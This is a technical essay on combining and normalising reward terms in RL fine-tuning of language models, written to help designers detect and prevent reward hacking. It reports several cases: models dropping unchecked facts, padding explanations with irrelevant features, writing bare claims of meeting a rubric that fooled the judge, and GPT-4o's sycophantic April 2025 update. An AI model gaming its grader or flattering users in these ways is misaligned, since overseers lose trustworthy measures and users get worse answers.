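MO-GRPO normalises each term and adds the results, without weights or the batch step. If the K terms are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. Ichihara and colleagues consider it a benefit that nobody has to tune the scales. But giving the terms equal influence is still a choice of weights, and few designers want brevity to count as much as correctness.

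The main experiment trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, estimates a translation's accuracy, and the other, jReadability, scores how easy the Japanese is to read. The readability score varied more between rollouts, so it dominated training under GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and still got 0.57 for accuracy.

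| Model and training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

The last column, from the language model judge GPT-4o-mini, is hard to interpret. MO-GRPO barely changed either of Qwen's scores, yet the judge preferred its translations 88.8% of the time. The judge must have responded to something that the two rewards hardly measure. The fall in Llama's accuracy score under GRPO is better evidence for the theory.

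Ichihara and colleagues also tested a simple problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and Dr. GRPO learned the two quieter rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. The test shows that a noisy reward can hinder learning of more precise ones, but it doesn't show how MO-GRPO handles conflicting rewards, because all three favoured the same actions on average.

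### Comparing length only among correct answers

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, looked at a correct-only reward of 1 − λL for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a share p of the group is correct and the correct answers have an average length of L̄, a correct answer's advantage before any division is

(1 − p) − λ(L − p·L̄)

They point out that this compares the answer's length with p·L̄ rather than L̄. If a quarter of the group is correct and those answers average 100 tokens, the comparison length is 25 tokens rather than 100. They argue that wrong answers make the length penalty too harsh by lowering the comparison length.

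The effect reduces the credit for being correct, but it doesn't change which correct answer training favours, because all correct answers are compared with the same length. Their average advantage is (1 − p)(1 − λL̄), so at λ = 0.002 and an average length of 100 tokens, they lose a fifth of it. The loss is largest on hard problems, where correct solutions tend to be long.

Their method computes two separate advantages. The one for accuracy is the rollout's score minus the average score of the other rollouts. The one for length works like this:

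1. Among the correct answers only, measure how many standard deviations each length lies above or below the mean.
2. Convert that number to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, which limits the effect of extreme lengths.
3. Subtract the average value of the other correct answers and multiply by the share of the group that is correct.

The total advantage is the accuracy part minus β times the length part, where β is the length weight, not the KL coefficient. Wrong answers have no length part. Four passing summaries of 80, 100, 100 and 120 tokens get advantages of +0.41β, 0, 0 and −0.41β, so the length weight still has an effect in a saturated group. The formula is undefined when exactly one answer is correct, so an implementation needs a rule for that case.

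Peng and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models. GSM8K is the easiest of their four test sets and AIME 2025 the hardest.

| Model and training | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, untrained | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| GRPO with plain length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| Separate length advantage | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |
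| DeepScaleR, untrained | 86.9% | 1,700 | 31.1% | 8,301 |
| GRPO with plain length penalty | 77.2% | 224 | 27.5% | 6,437 |
| Separate length advantage | 86.9% | 672 | 29.8% | 6,109 |

The plain penalty did most of its damage on the easy problems, as expected from the cancellation of λ, because easy prompts produce the most groups in which every answer is right. But the two methods differ in several ways, including that the plain penalty ran with GRPO's division and the new method ran without it, so the gain may not come from comparing correct answers with each other.

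Multiplying the length term by the pass rate protects long reasoning on hard problems and applies the full pressure to shorten on easy ones. For the incident summariser, a prompt is "easy" when every summary includes the four checked facts. On those prompts, the pressure to shorten falls on the refunds and the deadline, which are unchecked.

### Evidence from other tasks

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026, *BalCapRLa*) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to describe images. They combined three rewards: the share of the caption's statements that are correct and refer to something visible, the share of a reference caption's content that it covers, and the quality of the writing. They then trained the same model with the rewards summed before normalisation.

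| Training | Correctness and completeness | Answering questions from the caption | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | 131 |
| Terms normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | 203 |
| Terms summed first | 38.0 | 67.0 | 96 |

With the summed reward, the model ended up worse than before training and wrote much shorter captions. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine distinctions between rewards. The reward for correctness also seems to have outweighed the others, which would explain the shorter captions, since a caption with fewer statements has fewer chances to be wrong.

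Separate normalisation wasn't enough to prevent this. In the full method, the writing-quality reward counts only if the caption is between half and twice the length of the reference. When Ye and colleagues removed the lower limit and raised the upper one to three times the reference length, the average caption length fell to 80. A minimum length is a simple safeguard against wholesale deletion, but it doesn't ensure that the caption keeps any particular fact.

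In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without an answer key, rewarding both the share of rollouts that agreed on the answer and the model's confidence in its own tokens. Summing the rewards before normalising them lowered accuracy, and the confidence reward contributed roughly ten times as much to the update as the agreement reward. Normalising them separately helped, but training still deteriorated at around step 240 until the researchers added a penalty on certain tokens.

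Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LightningRL*, rewarded a model for accuracy and for speed, measured as the number of tokens produced per step. Normalising the two rewards separately left fewer near-ties between rollouts and gave a higher peak reward. The speed reward dominated in groups where every answer was wrong, so they discarded those prompts.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) objects that GDPO still adds the terms together before the update, so conflicting terms compete in the same step. In the mixed group, for example, the summary with three facts gets −1.73 for its verdict and +1.34 for brevity. In the paper's tests on science questions, GDPO scored 45.0 overall against 41.4 for summed GRPO on one model, but the methods were nearly level on two others, at 63.3 against 63.2 and 68.0 against 68.7.

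Their alternative, PRISM, trains a separate version of the model for each reward and another that represents failures, then blends their token predictions when generating text. The designer can change the blend after training. They report a score of 71.3 on the second model, eight points above GDPO, but that figure seems to be wrong, because averaging the component scores in the same way as for the other methods gives about 65.9. For every token, PRISM also has to compute one set of predictions per reward, plus one for the failure model.

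### Small differences at full size

Normalising each term separately can also inflate trivial differences, because dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. Four summaries of 99, 100, 100 and 101 tokens get brevity advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as summaries of 80, 100, 100 and 120 tokens. Likewise, when a judge's scores vary only by 0.01 at random, the resulting advantages are as large as when the judge finds a serious fault.

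Rare events get even more weight. If 63 of 64 rollouts satisfy a criterion, the one that fails gets −7.9 on that term. This is useful when the criterion requires the refund statement and the model has dropped it, but if the grader has missed a refund statement that is there, training pushes hard against a good summary.

Adding ε to the standard deviation helps only if ε is comparable to the differences the designer wants to ignore. For a length term in tokens, that might mean an ε of 5 or 10, not 0.0001. Hu and colleagues instead use a prompt only if its fastest and slowest rollouts differ in speed by a minimum amount. Dividing by the standard deviation over the whole batch can also keep a one-token difference small, as long as lengths vary more elsewhere in the batch.

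The batch step in GDPO can also undo the weights. Suppose the verdict has a weight of 1, the length term has a weight of w, the two are uncorrelated, and a share m of the groups still have different verdicts. After the batch step, the effective length weight is

w / √(w² + m)

| Groups where the verdict still varies | Effective length weight at w = 0.25 |
| --- | --- |
| All | 0.24 |
| Half | 0.33 |
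| One in ten | 0.62 |
| None | 1.00 |

When every group is saturated, w cancels just as λ did. Common optimisers such as Adam can have a similar effect, because they scale each update by the recent size of the gradients. A designer who wants steady pressure on length should therefore lower w as the verdict saturates.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a new term can also reduce the influence of an existing one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

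OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and says that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to how fresh the data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

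OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday 27 April, it could see the problem in the deployed model. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

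OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no formula or weights, so outsiders can't check how much the new signal contributed. But the dilution it describes is easy to reproduce. If the terms are equally weighted and uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is 0.71 with two terms and 0.58 with three. Adding a term therefore reduces the influence of all the others unless the designer raises their weights, even if each term is normalised separately.

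### Choosing and scheduling the weights

Changing a weight may have no visible effect. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. The share of AIME responses over the 4,000-token limit moved by at most 1.3 percentage points, not always in the expected direction. The share clearly rose only when they lowered the length weight to 0.25. They explain that a model pursues the easier reward first almost regardless of its weight, and staying under the limit is much easier than solving a competition problem.

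Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better than changing the weight. With this rule and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.7% on AIME, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of its responses were over the length limit. GRPO with the same rule scored 53.3%, with 29.2% over the limit. With the rule in place, lowering the length weight let responses grow steadily longer, as expected.

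For a reward with a verdict and a length term, it seems sensible to start with a length term that applies only to correct responses and a normalised length weight well below 1. The designer can then check how much weight each term actually has in training by calculating its correlation with the advantage on a sample of groups, and repeat the check whenever a term is added or the verdict begins to saturate.

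Some designers introduce a reward term gradually. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to reduce an image to a short list of facts and then answer a question from that list. The length penalty rises from zero to full strength during a warm-up period, so that the model learns to write a valid list before learning to shorten it. The model is trained with GDPO, which was about 2% more accurate on average than GRPO in the paper's tests.

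Gradually raising λ inside a reward that GDPO then normalises does little in groups where every answer is right, because a small λ there is almost as strong as a large one after normalisation. Chen and colleagues also raise the weight on the normalised advantage for the list, which does increase the pressure gradually. But their published formula lowers the weight on the original answer and its format by the same amount, down to zero at the end of the warm-up, after which nothing in the reward checks either of them directly.

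### Content that no term measures

When terms are normalised separately, a term with a weight of 0.25 has about a quarter of the influence of one with a weight of 1, at least while both vary. This is an improvement for content that some term measures. But in the table for the mixed group, the summary with only the four checked facts ranks first at both length weights. No positive length weight would put the complete summary ahead of it, because including the refunds and the Friday deadline lowers the normalised brevity without raising the normalised verdict.

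Suppose the designer adds a term that is 1 if the summary mentions the deadline and 0 if it doesn't, with a weight of 1. In the mixed group, only the complete summary mentions the deadline, so it gets +1.73 on the new term and the others each get −0.58. At a length weight of 0.25, the complete summary's total before the batch step rises from +0.24 to +1.97, and the total for the summary with only the four checked facts falls from +0.69 to +0.11.

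## Testing the reward before and during training

A designer can add a term for the Friday deadline only after noticing that the reward doesn't cover it. The designer can find such gaps without training a model by editing good responses and running each edited version through the reward code. Other faults appear only once the model starts to optimise the reward, so the designer also needs measurements that are not part of the reward.

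### Removing one statement at a time

The deletion test starts with responses that the intended reader would call good. Someone who knows the reader's work marks the statements the reader needs, preferably before seeing any scores. The designer then removes each statement in turn and records how the reward changes. For the incident summary at λ = 0.002, the results are:

| Statement removed | Change in verdict | Saved on length | Change in reward |
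| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of the four checked facts | −0.25 | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Refunds | 0 | 0.04 | +0.04 |
| Friday deadline | 0 | 0.04 | +0.04 |

If the reward rises when the designer removes something the reader needs, the model will probably learn to leave it out. The reward is also faulty if it falls sharply when the designer removes something the reader doesn't need, because it then encourages unnecessary text.

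Deleting one statement at a time can give the wrong answer when statements overlap. If a summary gives the cause in two separate 20-token statements, removing either one raises the reward by 0.04, so the grader appears not to check the cause, but removing both lowers the reward by 0.17. The designer should therefore remove overlapping statements together as well as separately. The designer should also try shortening statements, because a grader that detects a missing refund statement may still accept "refunds pending".

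A language model judge adds noise. Suppose it overlooks each checked fact 5% of the time. The difference between two scorings of the same summary then has a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a single comparison can't reveal a change of 0.04. Averaging over about 240 summaries reduces the standard error to 0.01.

### Padding, paraphrases and empty answers

The designer should also try edits that add text. Repeating a statement in the incident summary lowers the reward by 0.04, as it should. Adding a list of possible causes to a summary that lacks the cause raises the reward by 0.01 on average, so the length term is slightly too weak to prevent this padding. Other useful tests are to add a true but irrelevant sentence or a sentence claiming that the response is complete.

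Paraphrases show how much the score changes when the content stays the same. If a content edit changes the score no more than a paraphrase does, the change is weak evidence that the grader detected the edit. If paraphrases consistently score higher or lower than the original, the grader is responding to style.

Finally, the designer should check that an empty response doesn't score higher than a failed attempt, as it does under the basic formula.

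### The edit test on clinical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran a test of this kind by editing 300 clinical answers. The table gives the average change in reward, in points out of 100, under the weighted sum, under the same criteria grouped without rewording, and under ProRubric.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped | ProRubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name a medical item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
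| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer can gain about six points by dropping its key advice and naming one extra item. Grouping removes the points for naming items, and ProRubric penalizes the needless test. But none of the three rewards deducts more than 2.2 points for deleting the key advice. ProRubric's better training results therefore probably come more from how it handles additions than from any protection against omissions.

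The researchers also tested their fixed criterion that an answer should address the question and stay in scope. The training judge marked it unmet on 54.0% of the original answers. Adding rubric terms raised that share to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%, close to the 56.3% for paraphrases. The criterion detects padding but almost never detects the missing advice, although a designer might expect "answers the question" to cover both.

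Edit tests show what a reward pays for, but they don't reliably predict how much harm training will do. The researchers repeated two of the edits in other domains and compared them with the results of training on the weighted sum:

| Domain | Naming an item | Adding correct material nobody asked for | Appropriateness after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
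| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

Medicine had the largest reward increases for both edits and the largest fall in appropriateness. The other domains don't follow this pattern. The reward for extra material was slightly higher in writing than in dialogue, yet appropriateness rose in writing and fell in dialogue. The researchers have no explanation for the improvement in writing.

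### A task with an exact reward

Most studies of reward hacking have to estimate intended quality using people or other models. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can calculate a precisely defined version of that quality. The task is for a model to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked an AI agent's request to use a tool. Each decision depends on up to ten features, such as the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so the program can check them all.

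A minimal sufficient reason is a set of features whose values settle the decision whatever the other features are, with no feature to spare. A decision can have several such reasons. The program extracts the features that an explanation cites and calculates:

precision P = cited features that belong to any minimal sufficient reason / all cited features

recall Q = the largest share of any one minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites

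exact reward = 2PQ / (P + Q), minus fixed penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision

In one logged example, the model cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, which gave a reward of 0.55.

The researchers then made graders that were wrong in known ways. One checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. A second, the sufficiency grader, scores how close the cited features come to determining the decision, so citing irrelevant features doesn't lower the score. A third scores only recall. Others misread citations at random, confuse related features, or use a policy with one rule missing. The last uses a language model to extract the citations.

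### Selection error

Before training, the researchers measured each grader's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations with different exact rewards, with a tie counting as half an error. They used explanations for 60 cases, written to be faithful, partial, padded or wrong in other ways. The decision-only grader had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. The sufficiency grader had an error of 0.208, mostly because it can't detect padding.

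A designer can also calculate the selection error of a composite reward. The incident summaries with six, five, four and three statements and the empty response form ten pairs. If more statements are always better, the verdict alone has a selection error of 0.15 because it ties on three pairs. With the length term at λ = 0.002, the reward gets those three pairs wrong, and the error rises to 0.30.

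The result depends on which responses the designer compares. If the designer compares only the three summaries that contain all the checked facts, the selection error is 0.5 for the verdict and 1 for the reward with the length term. A well-trained model writes mostly summaries like these. A reward can therefore have a low average error on a varied set of test responses and still always be wrong about the responses training will compare.

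### What training did with the faulty graders

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each grader for 150 steps and also recorded the exact reward. The model started with an exact reward of 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. Where the table gives two results, they come from two runs.

| Grader used in training | Selection error | Exact reward after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
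| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random misreading, 5% | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random misreading, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random misreading, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Related features confused | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |

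The figure for the language model judge comes from a second set of test explanations.

In the first sufficiency run, the grader's score reached 0.940 on the held-out cases while the exact reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose during training from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations became shorter, going from 65 words to 57 in the first run and from 68 to 58 in the second. The model was padding its explanations with irrelevant features while using fewer words, so neither a length plot nor a per-token penalty would clearly have caught it.

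The graders with one rule missing or with confused features did little harm. Their scores were sometimes far from the exact reward, but they usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on ranking.

For the 13 runs with faulty graders, the researchers fitted a rough formula:

damage ≈ b × selection error × share of steps on which the rewards differ

Damage is the exact reward lost compared with training on the exact grader. The factor b was 1.81 for optimistic graders, whose scores are too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The researchers think optimistic graders do more damage because they reward a bad behaviour that the model can easily reach, whereas pessimistic ones mostly lose the signal from good behaviour. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, close to the observed 0.20. For the decision-only run,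 it gives 0.07, but the observed damage was 0.16. The researchers fitted the formula after seeing these results, so a proper test required predicting new runs.

### What replicated

The researchers rewrote the training code in another framework and ran it with two base models and various settings. The direction of the main result held. The sufficiency grader did damage in all ten new runs, and the damage was more than two standard errors from zero in seven of them. Optimistic graders again did more harm than pessimistic ones with the same selection error.

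The size of the damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new runs, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original ones. For the first new sufficiency run, the formula predicted 0.311 and the observed damage was 0.084. The researchers tested whether the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision or the amount of training explained the difference, and none did. The ratio between the two values of b was 3.2 in the new runs, but the interval, from 1.0 to 10.5, is too wide for the estimate to be much use.

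They also ported 14 real access policies. The decision-only grader again had a selection error near one half (0.488), and the sufficiency grader was again optimistic. But the task was too easy to be useful for training. Even with the exact grader, 85 of 150 steps produced no update, and none of the faulty graders did measurable damage.

Designers can therefore use selection error to compare graders, but not to forecast how much quality a run will lose. The evidence comes from models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer on one narrow kind of explanation, and several of the original graders had only one run.

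### When the verdict stops separating rollouts

The decision-only run had a different problem. Almost every rollout stated the right decision, so on 137 of the 150 steps all eight rollouts got the same reward and the model learned nothing from those steps. Arunkumar and colleagues call this starvation.

A length term would make the rewards on those steps differ again, but only by length, so on 91% of steps training would only shorten the explanations. The run would also look healthier, because every step would produce an update.

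Before training, a short pilot without the length term can show how often length will be the only thing training acts on. The designer measures this as the share of groups in which every rollout gets the same verdict. If that share is high, the designer can add criteria on which the rollouts differ, use harder prompts or leave the length term out of tied groups.

A grader can produce few tied rewards and still give inaccurate verdicts. In the runs with random misreading, the rewards differed on every step, partly because of the grader's errors.

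### What to plot during training

During training, the designer should evaluate the model on a fixed set of prompts that it never trains on. Checking every 25 steps seems reasonable, and more often at the start, because the clinical model's appropriateness under the weighted sum fell mostly in the first 50 steps.

| Signal | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict, with each component separate | It rises while outside measures stall or fall | It also rises when the model exploits the grader |
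| Length, as an average and a range | A rapid change, or a growing number of very short responses | Useless words can replace useful ones at the same length |
| Share of groups with tied verdicts | It approaches 100% | Random grading errors break ties |
| Recall on held-out questions | It falls below the starting model's | It covers only what the questions ask about |
| Scores from graders outside training | They stop rising while the verdict rises | Those graders may share the training grader's blind spots |
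| Rates of empty, truncated, refused, malformed and deferred responses | A steady rise in any of them | The model may find a form that the detector doesn't count |

Tracking each component separately matters because a combined score can improve while one part gets worse. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the model from the sufficiency run on unseen real policies. It cited nearly every feature, which gave it a recall of 0.965. Its precision of 0.702 was nearly the lowest of the six models compared, but its combined score of 0.779 was the highest.

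For the incident summariser, the held-out questions would include whether any customers are still waiting for refunds and what will expire on Friday. The designer should break down recall by type of question. If only 15 of 300 outages involve refunds, a model that never mentions refunds lowers average recall across outages by at most five percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. If recall on refunds falls, the designer may want to add the refund questions to the reward. The designer then has to replace them in the held-out set with new questions, because the old ones no longer give an independent check.

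An outside grader is most useful when it differs from the training grader in both model family and instructions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader. For 27.5% of the physicians' criteria, Doubao-lite accepted the untrained model's answer but DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected it. After training on the weighted sum, this share rose to 44–46%. A designer who used only Doubao-lite would have missed much of the damage.

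Graders from other families can still miss the same problems if they use the same rubric, as the three frontier judges did when they preferred the trained medical model. Removing the rubric doesn't necessarily fix this. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons without a rubric. When the same judge applied a separate criterion against needless or repeated material, the trained model's answers almost never passed, while the untrained model's passed 35% to 42% of the time. In its overall preferences, the judge gave more weight to the added completeness than to the excess material.

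Researchers should also read a small sample of responses alongside the scores. The sample should include the responses with the highest reward and the shortest ones that pass, next to the starting model's responses to the same prompts, so that readers can see what was left out.

### A signal from the model's own probabilities

Running several strong judges at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. At each checkpoint, the model writes ten responses per prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same model finds each response with and without the rubric:

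Δ = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token. If a response has an average of −0.50 with the rubric and −0.62 without it, its contribution is −0.12. As the model learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it, Δ rises towards zero.

In four training runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the reward from the panel of three frontier judges. Correlations this high are common between two curves that both rise and then flatten, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. With the weak grader, the gap and the panel's reward both peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed, while the training grader's score kept rising until the end or close to it. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps (four checkpoints) of the panel's reward, so it gives only an approximate stopping point.

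The gap can't reveal a fault in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept improving to the end, although judges without the rubric preferred the starting model. If the incident summariser's rubric leaves out the refunds, a model that sees the rubric may leave them out too, and that omission would improve the gap. None of these runs had a length term, so its effect on the gap is unknown.

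### Asking the grader for evidence

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, describe a model that learned to produce claims that its answers met the rubric. They first fine-tuned it on answers from a stronger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. They then used reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Given a request to derive a physics formula, the trained model produced an answer with statements that it contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks, while another model's answer with actual formulas got 0.648.

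After 600 steps on science questions, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the model's responses. When the researchers regraded those responses with the same judge but told it not to give credit for bare claims, the model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. They also tested a model with different training before reinforcement learning. It had learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities on responses it wrote itself. The search flagged 1.7% of this model's responses, and its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

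For their final comparison of training methods, Wang and colleagues used a stricter procedure with another judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge had to quote the passage that met each content criterion, and the researchers checked that the quotation appeared in the response. A program can do this check with little compute, and a judge that has to find a passage is less likely to accept a mere promise of the content.

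With a length term, a summary that only claims to cover the facts can score higher than one that states them. At λ = 0.002, stating the four checked facts in the incident summary takes 80 tokens, and the reward is 0.84. If the model instead writes "This summary covers the times, cause, region and repair" in 12 tokens, and the judge marks all four facts as present based on that claim, the reward is 0.976. The designer should add a sentence like this to the edit tests.

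A quotation shows only that the text is in the response, and both a guess at the cause and "refunds pending" can supply one. Quotations also don't help with content that the rubric never mentions. Regrading only flagged responses misses any exploit that avoids the listed phrases. In a separate run where the stronger model had no explicit instruction to maximise the score, the trained model wrote outlines of answers instead, and the judge gave those credit too.

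### Planting a known fault

Plots that show no problem may mean that nothing is wrong or that the plots can't detect what is wrong. One way to tell is to introduce a fault deliberately and check whether the plots show it. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 2026 testbed CHERRL reproduces reward hacking by injecting biases into judges. The exact-reward study applies the same idea with its faulty graders.

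To test whether monitoring catches missing content, the designer can plant a gap in the grader instead of a bias. In a short trial run, the designer removes the incident grader's check on which customers had problems but keeps the held-out question about them. If the model stops including that fact, recall on the question should fall, which would show that the monitoring catches omissions of this kind. If no signal changes, the designer has found a fault in the monitoring before relying on it in the main run.

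The designer could plant a bias by adding 0.05 to the verdict of any summary that says "No further action is needed". The phrase's six tokens lower the reward by 0.012, so including it raises the reward by a net 0.038. The phrase is also dangerous, because an engineer who believes it may ignore the Friday deadline. An outside grader should flag the problem well before most summaries contain the phrase.

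Detecting a planted fault is not strong evidence that the monitoring would catch a natural one. The designer knows what to look for, and a planted fault such as a fixed phrase is much easier to find than a natural one such as a judge's preference for confident wording. Missing a planted fault is stronger evidence that the monitoring is inadequate.

### When to stop

It is best to set a stopping rule before training, while there is no attractive reward curve to defend. A workable version for the incident summariser is:

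1. Measure the starting model's held-out recall, outside-grader score and outcome rates on 300 prompts.
2. Mark a checkpoint as failed if recall is more than two standard errors below the starting value, if the outside score is that far below its best so far, or if any outcome rate passes a preset limit.
3. Stop after two failed checkpoints in a row.
4. Return to the checkpoint with the best outside score among those that passed, and test it on fresh prompts.

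With 300 prompts and one question for each, a recall of 90% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of roughly 2.5, so a fall of more than five points counts as a failure. If true recall doesn't change, each checkpoint still has about a 2% chance of failing on recall. Over 20 independent checkpoints, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 37%, but requiring two failures in a row reduces it to about 1%.

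The last step needs fresh prompts because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. If the starting model is the best checkpoint, stopping earlier won't help, and the designer has to change the reward or the training setup.

A fall in quality can come from the training setup rather than the reward. Under an earlier, less stable setup, one of Arunkumar and colleagues' runs collapsed to 0.401 even though it used the exact reward. To tell the two causes apart, the designer can reverse the deletion test by adding the missing statement back to the trained model's responses and scoring them again. If restoring the refunds lowers the reward by 0.04, the model did what it was rewarded for. If it raises the reward, the cause is more likely to be the training setup, such as the learning rate or how the algorithm normalises the terms.
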